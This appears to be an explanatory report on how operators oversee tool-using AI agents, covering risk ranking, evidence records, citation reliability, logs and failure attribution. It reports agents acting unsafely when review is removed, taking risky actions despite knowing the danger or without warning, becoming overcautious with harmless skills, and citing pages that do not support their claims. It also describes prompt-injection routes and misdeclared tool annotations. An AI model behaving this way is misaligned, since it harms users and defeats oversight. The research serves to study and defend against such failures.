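Some frameworks give a whole agent a single risk rating. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places a hypothetical tool-using agent in its "high risk" tier, mainly because the agent can access many systems and data could leak from it in several ways. That rating can help an organisation decide whether to deploy the agent. But if the interface showed the same rating for every action, reading a response time would look as risky as restarting the servers.

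Incident severity affects the decision in another way, by raising the cost of delay. If an incident costs 1,000 a minute, a ten-minute wait for approval costs 10,000, which may exceed the expected loss from the fix. But a severe incident doesn't make the fix safer, so the screen should show the cost of delay separately from the fix's risk.

### Two queues in opposite order

Suppose an agent proposes two actions and the operator has time to check one.

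| Action | Confidence | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old payment records | 95% | 100,000 | 5% × 100,000 = 5,000 |
| Move a support ticket to another team | 70% | 50 to undo | 30% × 50 = 15 |

An operator who starts with the action the agent is least confident about will check the ticket. Sorting by expected loss puts the deletion first, because the deletion's is more than 300 times the ticket's. The agent would have to be 99.985% confident in the deletion for its expected loss to fall to 15.

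We can use the same figures to decide which actions to review. If a review costs 40 in engineer time, reviewing the ticket isn't worthwhile, because even a perfect review saves only 15 on average. Reviewing the deletion is worthwhile if it catches at least 0.8% of the mistakes.

These calculations assume that the confidence figures are calibrated. If actions marked "95%" are right only 75% of the time, the deletion's expected loss is 25,000. Miscalibration is less likely to change the order of the queue. The loss from the ticket is at most 50, so the deletion stays first unless its true chance of error is below 0.05%. An organisation can therefore rank actions roughly by risk before it has tested the agent's confidence.

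*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) combines confidence and risk in one rule. A small model proposes each action, and separate software estimates the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is above a set limit, a larger model takes over the step. The limit is lower for actions that change or delete things. In a test of 52 tasks, the system carried out 2 wrong actions in the riskier categories, compared with 8 when the small model worked alone. The numbers are small, and another model did the checking instead of a person.

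### Where expected loss misleads

A 5% chance of losing 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing 5 million both have an expected loss of 5,000, but a company might absorb the first loss and not survive the second. The smaller probability is also much harder to establish. Even after 300 similar actions without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would make the expected loss 50,000 when 5 million is at stake.

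A screen should show the worst plausible loss beside the expected loss, and some actions should need approval no matter how unlikely a mistake seems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates absolute rules from risk scores. For example, a policy might forbid sending personal data outside the organisation without explicit approval, whatever the risk score. The system uses the score only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

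If an agent proposes sending patient records to an outside clinic, there may be no reliable estimate of the harm from sending them to the wrong one. Software that treats the missing estimate as zero will put the action at the bottom of the queue. The interface should label the action "harm unknown" and rank it high until someone assesses the harm.

An estimate of an action's potential harm may also leave out people outside the organisation. The developers Lee and colleagues interviewed put product and business risks ahead of effects such as the loss of users' privacy. An estimate based on those priorities would make an action look safe when most of the harm falls on customers.

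Small risks can also add up. If an agent moves 1,000 tickets a day at an expected loss of 15 each, the expected daily loss is 15,000. One misunderstood rule may cause all the mistakes at once, but an operator who sees one ticket at a time can't see the total.

### How software assigns a risk label

The simplest way to rate automation risk is to give each tool a fixed tier. *Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns a weight of 0.5 to tools that read internal data, 1 to tools that read from outside services, 2.5 to tools that make reversible changes and 5 to tools that make irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. The paper warns against rating an agent by adding up its tools' weights, because forty tools that read internal data would count as much as four that move money. It therefore limits how much the number of tools can contribute to the rating.

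Fixed tiers are predictable and easy to audit, but they ignore the arguments of a call, so a payment of 5 and a payment of 500,000 get the same label.

Tools can also declare their own properties. MCP has four such declarations, called annotations, and assumes the worst if a tool leaves them out.

| Property | Assumed if missing | What it contributes to a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No | Whether the call changes anything |
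| Destructive | Yes | Part of reversibility |
| Idempotent | No | Whether repeating the call is safe |
| Open-world | Yes | Part of reach, and whether outside content may come back |

None of the four gives the chance of error, the size of the loss or the time left to catch a mistake. "Destructive" is also a poor substitute for "irreversible", because the protocol contrasts it with "additive". Sending a payment adds a record and destroys nothing, but the sender may never get the money back.

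The annotations are only as reliable as the server that supplies them. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges in a post about them that a server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Its reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* tells programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. According to the post, most client programs trust a server simply because someone installed it. None of them showed the annotations in approval prompts when the post appeared in March 2026.

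Even an accurate annotation of one tool can't describe the risk of combining it with others, which depends on everything the agent can do in a session. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe by itself. If the agent can also read web pages and send messages, hidden instructions on a page could make the agent send private mail to an attacker.

Context-dependent scoring rates an action's risk partly by its circumstances. The AWS security guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* combines the type of action and the resource it affects with details of the request, such as its time, source and any recent anomalies. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes software that also looks for dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address.

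AgentTrust reports an action's risk level separately from its confidence in that level, so an operator can tell a dangerous action from one that is hard to assess. On 300 test scenarios, it chose the expected response, such as allowing or blocking the action, 95.0% of the time, but the expected risk level only 73.7% of the time. Several risk levels can lead to the same response, so the response is often right even when the level is wrong. An operator who sorts a queue by risk level would notice the errors much more.

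A language model can also rate the risk, and may correctly assess situations that no rule anticipated. AWS warns that text in the request could cause the model to rate the request as low-risk. It recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision, with the model's rating as optional extra information. When AgentTrust consults a model, it keeps the more severe of the two assessments, so the model can raise the risk level but not lower it.

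Models also seem to give some components of risk too little weight. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) changed one feature of a scenario at a time and recorded what agents did next. When there was no safe way to carry out the request, agents acted unsafely in 60% of cases after a change to oversight, 57% after a change to the number of people or things affected, and 38% after a change that made the content of the action more harmful. Agents were thus better at avoiding obviously harmful actions than actions with a wide reach or no chance of review.

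Of 86 cases that agents had first handled safely, 45 became unsafe when the researchers removed the chance to review the action. In one example, agents first withheld customers' personal data but shared it after the user approved the sharing in advance and became unavailable. Some of that change may be due to the approval rather than the loss of review.

### Knowing the risk and acting anyway

Even a correct risk rating may not change what an agent does. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 328 recorded runs in which an agent took a risky action, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered. The study gave models three tests based on the same runs.

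| Test | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk in a short description | Above 98% |
| Recognise the risk in the full record | 60–88% |
| Act safely when continuing from just before the risky step | 5–26% |

The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes, risky" would have had a perfect score on the first two tests. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already failed, which made the third test unusually hard. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

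Still, the models contained knowledge that they weren't using. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the third test rose from 18% to 80% when a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action using a general description of the situation. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt raised the rate only to 55%.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) investigated why three openly available models sometimes judged that a policy should block an action but still preferred to take it. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to push the judgement towards "block", the preference for the action shifted only 1–4% as much as when they targeted the action itself. The experiment measured preferences among listed tool calls, not behaviour in a live system, but it suggests that better risk judgements alone may not make agents safer.

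Newer agents more often take risky actions without giving a warning than despite giving one. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave agents 263 skills (add-on packages of instructions) that contained hidden dangers. Across 15 combinations of model and agent software, agents reported the danger but took the risky action in 2–8% of cases, and took it without any warning in 13–49%. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that agents refused in words but made the call anyway in only 0.1% of cases, compared with a baseline rate of 10.6% for unsafe calls.

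These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, who asked the models directly about risk, because Liu and colleagues counted only warnings that agents volunteered. An agent that would have recognised the danger if asked could still count as unaware. If a screen shows no warning from the agent, that is therefore weak evidence of safety. The surrounding software should request a separate risk assessment and hold the action if the risk is rated "high".

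Prompting agents to look for danger can reduce unsafe actions, but it can also make agents overcautious. Liu and colleagues wrote safety instructions and loaded them before the agent used each skill, which cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe actions from 44% to 22%. Letting the agent decide whether to load them had almost no effect. But across the models tested, loading them every time made agents overcautious with 22.5% of harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional.

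### Slower recovery after more automation

How likely an operator is to catch a mistake also depends on how much of the work is automated. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the degree of automation (DOA). More automation improved performance and reduced workload when it worked, but made performance worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

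More automation went with worse human performance after a failure, most strongly when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.34 overall, and −0.90 in experiments that included this change. The second figure is rough because few experiments measured recovery. In the payment service, adding a change agent to a diagnosis agent also extends automation from analysing information to choosing actions.

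A later experiment supports part of this finding. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted conflicts, meaning aircraft that might come too close to each other, and for the other half it resolved conflicts itself by changing an aircraft's altitude. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, and students with the highlighting version resolved those six faster. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or overloaded than usual, so a risk estimate based on an alert operator may be too low near the end of a shift.

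Evidence from experienced operators is less clear. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with experts in a full nuclear plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that in that experiment a plant valve failed to close, while the automated assistant kept working. They also note that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators' own ratings followed the predicted pattern. They consider the question open for real workplaces.

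The dispute matters for the payment service because either kind of failure could happen there. If the servers fail while the agents work correctly, more automation may help the operator, as it might have in the simulator. If the change agent makes the wrong change, the operator has to notice the error and take over, and the lumberjack effect predicts the most trouble in that situation.

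## Evidence sources behind a claim

An agent's report can't establish by itself what happened, so the operator needs evidence. Evidence is an observation, with its source and time, that supports or contradicts a claim on the screen. For example, if the payment service's monitoring system measured a response time of 2,400 milliseconds at 14:02, that reading is evidence that a group of servers was slow.

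Screens often put other things where evidence should be:

- A citation is a pointer to a source, such as a link to the monitoring dashboard. The operator still has to find out what the source contains.
- An explanation is an account of why something happened, such as "the servers are slow because they ran out of memory". It is a further claim and needs its own evidence.
- A stated reason is the agent's account of why it chose an action, such as "I restarted the servers to free their memory". It can describe the choice accurately even if memory was never the problem.

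A citation may not point to the source of a statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss, who found that a model's decision to attach a citation can be separated from whether the statement came from the cited passage. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chat answers draw on cited pages, search results that the model doesn't cite and, apparently, material from its training, so a list of citations doesn't show everything an answer is based on.

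### The fields of an evidence record

An operator needs five fields to check a piece of evidence.

| Field | Entry in the payment incident | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Monitoring system, slow server group | Taking the agent's paraphrase for a measurement |
| Time observed | 14:02 | Taking an old reading for a current one |
| Exact value or passage | 2,400 ms (normally 200 ms) | Accepting "slow" or "healthy" without a figure |
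| Claim it bears on | "One group of servers is slow" | Using the reading to back a different claim |
| Direction | Supports | Overlooking evidence against the claim |

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run online services, recommends adding details such as the normal value, the query that produced the reading and a link to the original record. The normal value matters because 2,400 milliseconds could be ordinary for some services. The query lets a colleague repeat the measurement.

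Software can copy the source, time and value of a piece of evidence from the log. Deciding which claim the value relates to, and whether it supports or contradicts that claim, takes judgement. If the agent makes these two decisions, they are further claims by the agent. For numerical claims, a fixed rule can replace the agent's judgement, for example by defining "recovered" as staying below 300 milliseconds for five minutes. For claims in prose, the screen can show the source passage beside the claim and let the operator judge.

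Some systems also sign their records cryptographically. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a record's integrity, origin and time as separate properties, and notes that signing does not show that the content is valid. If a faulty sensor incorrectly reports 200 milliseconds, the signature shows only that nobody has altered the reading.

### Authoritative, consultative and untrusted sources

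Bilal and colleagues sort the sources that network operators use into three classes, and rate live measurements as "mixed".

| Class | Examples | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Policies written as code, signed configuration baselines, verified network maps | The live system may have drifted away from them |
| Consultative | Operating manuals, tickets, reviews of past incidents | Outdated steps, missing details, hindsight |
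| Untrusted | Chat logs, documents from outside, log text that users can influence | False statements or hidden instructions |
| Mixed | Logs, performance measurements, records of individual requests | Gaps in coverage, misleading signals, biased samples |

Even an authoritative source has authority only over certain questions. Bilal and colleagues write the mismatch between the intended and actual state of a network at time *t* as

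Δₜ = d(xₜ desired, xₜ realised)

where *d* might count the rules that the live network violates. Policies and baselines establish the desired state, but only measurements can establish the realised one. A signed configuration that assigns 30% of payment traffic to a group of servers doesn't show that the group is receiving 30%. Likewise, the change freeze settles whether the agent may shift traffic, but has no bearing on whether the servers are slow.

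The screen should show the class of evidence behind a claim because an agent's paraphrase hides it. "The second server group can take the extra load" reads the same whether it came from a verified capacity record or a stranger's chat message. Bilal and colleagues would let untrusted text suggest hypotheses but would require an independent check before it leads to a change. Operators can apply that rule only if they can see the class. The screen should also show the evidence's age beside the class, since an operating manual can go out of date the day someone changes the system it describes.

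It also helps to show how far an item is from a measurement. In their history of network automation, Zhang and colleagues divide a network's knowledge into layers: raw counters and logs, a picture of the current state, models that predict the effects of changes, and outside documents. "Response time is 2,400 milliseconds" belongs to the lowest layer. "Moving traffic would bring it down to 300" is a model's prediction, even if the agent displays it next to the reading.

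### Hard cases

A genuine source may not support the claim it is attached to. Suppose the diagnosis agent writes that slow servers are causing failed payments, and links to the dashboard. The dashboard is real and up to date, and it shows slow servers, but it contains nothing about failed payments. The screen should split the sentence into two claims, that the servers are slow and that they are causing failed payments. It should attach the dashboard reading to the first and show the second without evidence.

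A reading taken at 14:02 remains correct about 14:02, but it can become stale. How long it stays useful depends on what it measures, since a server's location may stay the same for years while its response time changes within seconds. It also depends on what has happened since the reading. If the agent tried to restart the servers at 14:07, "Taken before the restart" is a better label than "8 minutes old", because the restart may have made the reading obsolete immediately.

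When two sources disagree, the screen should show both values and what each one measured. For example, the monitoring system might report a response time of 200 milliseconds while customers' phones report 3,000. Both could be right, because the phones' figure includes travel time across the internet. The average, 1,600, describes neither. Counting sources doesn't settle the disagreement either, since three dashboards that draw on one faulty sensor will all show the same wrong value. Bilal and colleagues include repeated contradictory observations among the conditions that should make an agent stop or hand over to a person.

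A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found the thing if it existed. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a restart caused payment errors, and a search of the logs finds none. If the logs capture such errors 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. If the logs capture only 20% of them, the chance is still about 44%. The record of an empty search should therefore include the query, the period searched and the known gaps in coverage.

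The interface must show "searched and found nothing" differently from "did not search". *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* similarly recommends recording missing observations explicitly, since a component with many sensors can otherwise look more suspicious than its neighbours just because it produces more evidence.

### No reading after the restart

With these fields, the claims in the payment incident look like this. The report's own two claims are the last two rows.

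| Claim | Evidence | Source | Time | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of servers is slow | 2,400 ms, normally 200 ms | Monitoring system | 14:02 | Supports, as of 14:02 |
| Traffic has been rebalanced | Request blocked | Change-freeze decision | 14:05 | Contradicts |
| The service is stabilising | None since the restart attempt at 14:07 | – | – | No evidence |

An interface can easily hide the empty row. If the agent attached a dashboard link to "stabilising", the claim would look as well supported as any other. "Stabilising" describes a trend, so the operator needs at least two readings from after 14:07 to fill the row.

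### How often AI citations support their claims

Most measurements of AI citations concern answers drawn from documents. Some models still invent references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of questions about neurological intensive care, found that more than a quarter of references matched no real publication.

Agents that search the web mostly avoid this problem, but they often cite pages that don't support their claims, which is harder to notice. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the attached claim only 39–77% of the time.

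AI-generated medical answers can also contain claims that their cited sources don't support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, on 3,611 health questions. One overview included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to support every claim with an exact quotation from clinical guidelines.

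| Study | Test | Claims that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, leading models | The linked page supports the claim | 39–77% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | A cited page supports the statement | About 57% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Exact quotations support the whole claim by themselves | 13–78% |

These figures depend heavily on the test. Onweller and colleagues applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, which may penalize a model that meant the citation to support only the last sentence. Agnoli and colleagues could test only about half of the statements they found, and corrected their result because their software was stricter than human judges. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists scores of 78% to 94% from one earlier benchmark, while the best system on another reached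 65%.

A claim can be true even if the quotation given for it doesn't fully support it. Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% and partially supported nearly all the others. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had usually quoted too little, so software that checks each quotation could prompt the model to quote more.

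Longer searches made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so an operator would have seen little sign of the decline. The researchers suspect that the models had too much material to combine accurately.

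*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through systems in which several agents pass research to each other. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages that an agent copied directly contained mistakes, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of a whole set of search results. The test was easier for copied passages, because they keep their source automatically. In another system, summaries of single documents had fewer mistakes than copied passages (0.9% against 6.4%). Merging many sources therefore seems to be harmful, though summarising is not always. An evidence panel should keep each observation with its own source.

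Designers who measure their own tools also have to choose what to divide by. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) defines two rates:

Claim support rate = N₂ / N

Conditional support rate = N₂ / N_A

*N* is the number of important claims, N_A the number with evidence that someone can inspect and assess, and N₂ the number with full support. If a report makes ten important claims, attaches such evidence to four and fully supports all four, the conditional rate (N₂/N_A) is 100% but the claim support rate (N₂/*N*) is 40%. Leaving weak claims without evidence raises the conditional rate but not the claim support rate.

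Besides the unsupported citations, the Google audit found that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. A claim can match a source that is wrong, or be correct without a supporting source. Evidence helps only if someone uses it to check the claim.

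### Trust without checking

People tend to trust an AI answer more when it has citations, even invalid or irrelevant ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, some of whom saw AI answers with reference links. The links raised trust by the same amount whether or not they were valid, although the increase was significant for only three of the nine topics. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' choices between AI answers, found that irrelevant citations made an answer more popular by almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

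In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were random, taken from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, but less than relevant ones did. The random web addresses may have looked more obviously wrong than the invalid links in Li and Aral's experiment.

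Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking only meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. Those who checked random citations rated the answers 7.55 out of 10, about the same as answers without citations (7.73). Checking may have removed the undeserved trust that random citations created, but the people who checked may also have been more doubtful to begin with.

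Other studies also found that people rarely check sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students still hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in each system, and were mostly satisfied with the answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of the overview's most prominent sources, though many of those searches probably didn't need checking.

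Experts may be harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices that researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. Those researchers slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider range of sources. In a smaller set of 169 choices, experts marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot that fault without opening a source, so the result doesn't show that experts check whether the source supports the claim.

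None of these people was responsible for a live system, and an operator has more reason to look. But a link that nobody opens can do harm by making an unsupported claim more believable. **An operator's screen should therefore show the exact value or passage beside the claim, with the link as a way to see more.**

### Clinical decision support

Under US law, whether clinical decision support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether health professionals can review the evidence behind its recommendations. This software helps them make decisions about patients, for example by recommending a treatment. In 2016, Congress excluded some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. The current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the exclusion.

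Clinical decision support software has to meet four criteria to be exempt from FDA regulation as a device. The fourth, reproduced in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is that the software's purpose includes enabling professionals to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when treating an individual patient. Software that fails this criterion is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

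The criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, but doesn't require a clinician to review anything. According to the law firm Covington in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the guidance also covers only tools for professionals and doesn't specifically address AI.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Software previously had to give a list of recommendations to stay unregulated, but the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will now also tolerate a single recommendation if it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. When the software offers no alternatives to compare, the displayed evidence may be the only thing that prompts a clinician to reconsider the recommendation.

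The other change concerns urgent decisions, which the FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with mainly under the third criterion, on the kind of recommendation the software gives. The new version moves them to the fourth, on the grounds that a clinician making a time-critical decision may be unable to independently review the basis for the recommendation. The National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. Covington sees little practical change, and points out that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

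Critics can object that time pressure turns the review into a formality. With its change, the FDA partly accepted this for emergencies, but a doctor can be just as short of time in a routine appointment. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, AI Overviews with citations had 8.5 sources on average, so a doctor who spent one minute on each would use more than half of a fifteen-minute appointment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues make the same objection to citations of whole documents and propose exact quotations instead.

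A reasonable defence of the rule is that doctors don't need to review every recommendation. Access to the evidence lets them check any that look odd, and lets colleagues reconstruct the decision later. But a wrong recommendation may not look odd if it is fluently written. A hospital can test whether its own staff catch such errors by recording how often they open the evidence and whether they reject recommendations that the evidence doesn't support.

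## Showing which agents took part and which tools they called

A list of tool calls is the closest an operator can get to watching the run, since the average agent report covers only about one action in eleven. But a long run can contain hundreds of calls, and even a complete list doesn't show which agent caused a failure.

### The fields of an entry

A useful entry for a tool call has seven fields. The restart in the payment incident would fill them like this, if the slow servers are called Group A:

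| Field | Entry for the restart | Problem if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Change agent | The operator doesn't know which agent to stop or correct |
| Delegated by | Operator on duty | Nobody can trace the action back to a request |
| Permissions | Change agent's own account, payment servers only | An agent's action can look like a person's |
| Tool | Server restart | "Fixed the servers" could mean several operations |
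| Arguments | Group A, all 8 servers, at once | The action may be wider than its description |
| Result | No reply | A request looks like a completed change |
| Start and duration | 14:07, 30 seconds | The operator can't put the events in order |

The agent and its permissions need separate fields because agents often use a person's access. In the Kiro outage, a log with only the account name would have attributed the change to the engineer whose access the agent used. If one agent hands work to another, the "delegated by" field should show the whole chain back to a person.

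The software should copy the arguments from the call itself, because a call described as "Restart the slow servers" may cover all eight servers in a group when only five were slow. Duration can also correct a false impression. If the software stops waiting for a reply after 30 seconds, an entry of exactly 30 seconds shows that the wait timed out, not how long the restart took.

In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) call for recording at least the changes in an agent's state (such as starting or finishing), its detailed actions, and every exchange with a person. The exchanges matter because an operator's approval or correction may explain why an agent did something.

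In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also record everything the agent received before it acted. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs recorded this way. An AI model that searched the full records for the cause of each failure named the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the records left out the agents' inputs and the description of the system. An entry for the restart should therefore link to the reading that the change agent relied on.

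### How OpenTelemetry records a run

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It stores each operation as a span, which has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and a list of further details. A span also contains the identifier of its parent, the span that started it, so the spans from one run form a tree. The standard's conventions for generative AI include one type of span for invoking an agent and another for running a tool. The payment run might look like this:

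- Operator's request: fix slow payments
  - Diagnosis agent
    - Read response times (0.4 seconds)
  - Change agent
    - Shift traffic (0.1 seconds, error)
    - Restart servers (30 seconds, error)

OpenTelemetry calls the whole tree a trace. Programs pass the identifiers along with their requests, so spans from different agents can join the same tree. If one program drops the identifiers, its calls form a separate tree and may seem unrelated to the run.

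The tree supplies the agent, tool and duration, but its status field can only be "unset", "ok" or "error", so a blocked traffic shift and a restart with an unknown outcome may look the same. The conventions make tool arguments and results optional because these may contain sensitive data. An organisation that wants the agent's permissions in each entry will usually have to add them itself.

The tree shows which operation started which, but not which agent used another agent's information. For example, the diagnosis agent's reading led to the restart, but the two are on separate branches. OpenTelemetry allows links between branches, but the agents' software has to create them.

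### A wrong reading and the restart that followed

An agent took part in a run if the log records at least one of its actions. Deciding who was responsible for a failure means judging which step caused the failure and whose job it was to prevent it.

Suppose the diagnosis agent misreads the monitoring data and reports that Group B is slow, when the slow servers are in Group A. The change agent then restarts Group B, and payments fail. The change agent made the harmful call, but it responded appropriately to the report it received. An operator who looks only for that call may correct the change agent and leave the diagnosis agent's error unfixed.

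Researchers use two rules for such cases, and they can give different answers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a counterfactual test. They imagine correcting one step, keeping everything before it the same, and running the rest again. If the run would then succeed, that step was a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest such step:

t* = min {t : correcting step t makes the run succeed}

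Under this rule, the diagnosis agent is responsible because a correct reading would have sent the restart to the right servers. The change agent could also have prevented the failure by checking the reading, so its step may be decisive too, but the convention is to select the earlier step.

Under TraceElephant's rule, responsibility depends on each agent's role. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error and misses it, the failure belongs to that agent, because the run could still have recovered until then. So if the change agent's instructions required it to confirm the reading before any restart, it is now the responsible agent, even though the log is identical in both versions of the case.

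The cause of a failure may also lie outside the agents. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a food-ordering agent that fails to account for a customer's allergy. The customer may have written an ambiguous request, the agent may have passed it on badly, the underlying model may have left the allergy out of a summary, or a restaurant worker may not have checked the order. Because all of them took part, finding who was at fault requires a record of each decision.

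A screen should list participants as facts and show any finding about responsibility as a separate claim, along with the rule used to reach it. The operator is accountable for the run whichever rule is used.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

Failure attribution means identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in a failed run. Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs labeled with both. It contains 126 runs by automatically generated systems, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 runs by hand-built systems, averaging 51.6 steps (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026, *CoLFA*).

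Jin and colleagues compared several methods on Who&When and a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Their own method, ReCast, has a large language model read the run and trains a smaller model to recognise decisive errors from the large model's internal activity.

| Method | Who&When, shorter runs | Who&When, longer runs | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a step at random | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole run at once | 27% | 18% | 33% |
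| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

A second recent method has a similar gap between benchmarks in how often it names the exact step. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the steps by the words and parts of words in them. It found the right step in 91% of runs from Who&When Pro but only 27% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

The high figures come from artificial errors. *Who&When Pro* creates each failed run by replaying the start of a successful one and then injecting a fault, so everything before the fault is known to be sound. A natural error may look reasonable when it happens and cause visible trouble only many steps later. Training also explains part of the gap, because ReCast was trained on other Who&When Pro runs before its test there but had no such examples from Who&When. The lower figures are the better guide for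 an operator facing a real failure.

A high score on a failure-attribution test may reflect only where errors tend to occur. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a rule that always blames the last step is right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. That benchmark deliberately includes many runs in which the agent leaves something out, and the error in such runs is often labeled at the end. Anyone testing an attribution tool should first compare it with such a rule.

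Identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the faulty step. On TraceElephant, the model with full records identified the right agent 66% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still be scored as correct on the agent, because one agent may act many times. With only two agents, as in the payment incident, random guessing would identify the right one half the time.

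*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its test on Who&When Pro because existing methods found nearly all the errors in them. Those errors were probably easy to find partly because they had been injected and partly because each run had only one agent. In TraceElephant, where the failures occurred naturally, the model given full records found the decisive step in only about 30% of runs by SWE-Agent, a single coding agent.

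People don't always agree on which agent and step caused a failure. When experts independently labelled TraceElephant, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead builds its benchmark around several perspectives on the same failure.

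Sometimes an agent fails because the task or the test was defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave AI judges software tasks that agents had failed and asked them to distinguish these failures from the agent's own mistakes. The best judge, which could run the code, agreed with people (a kappa of 0.83) almost as closely as people agreed with each other (0.93). Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's mistakes.

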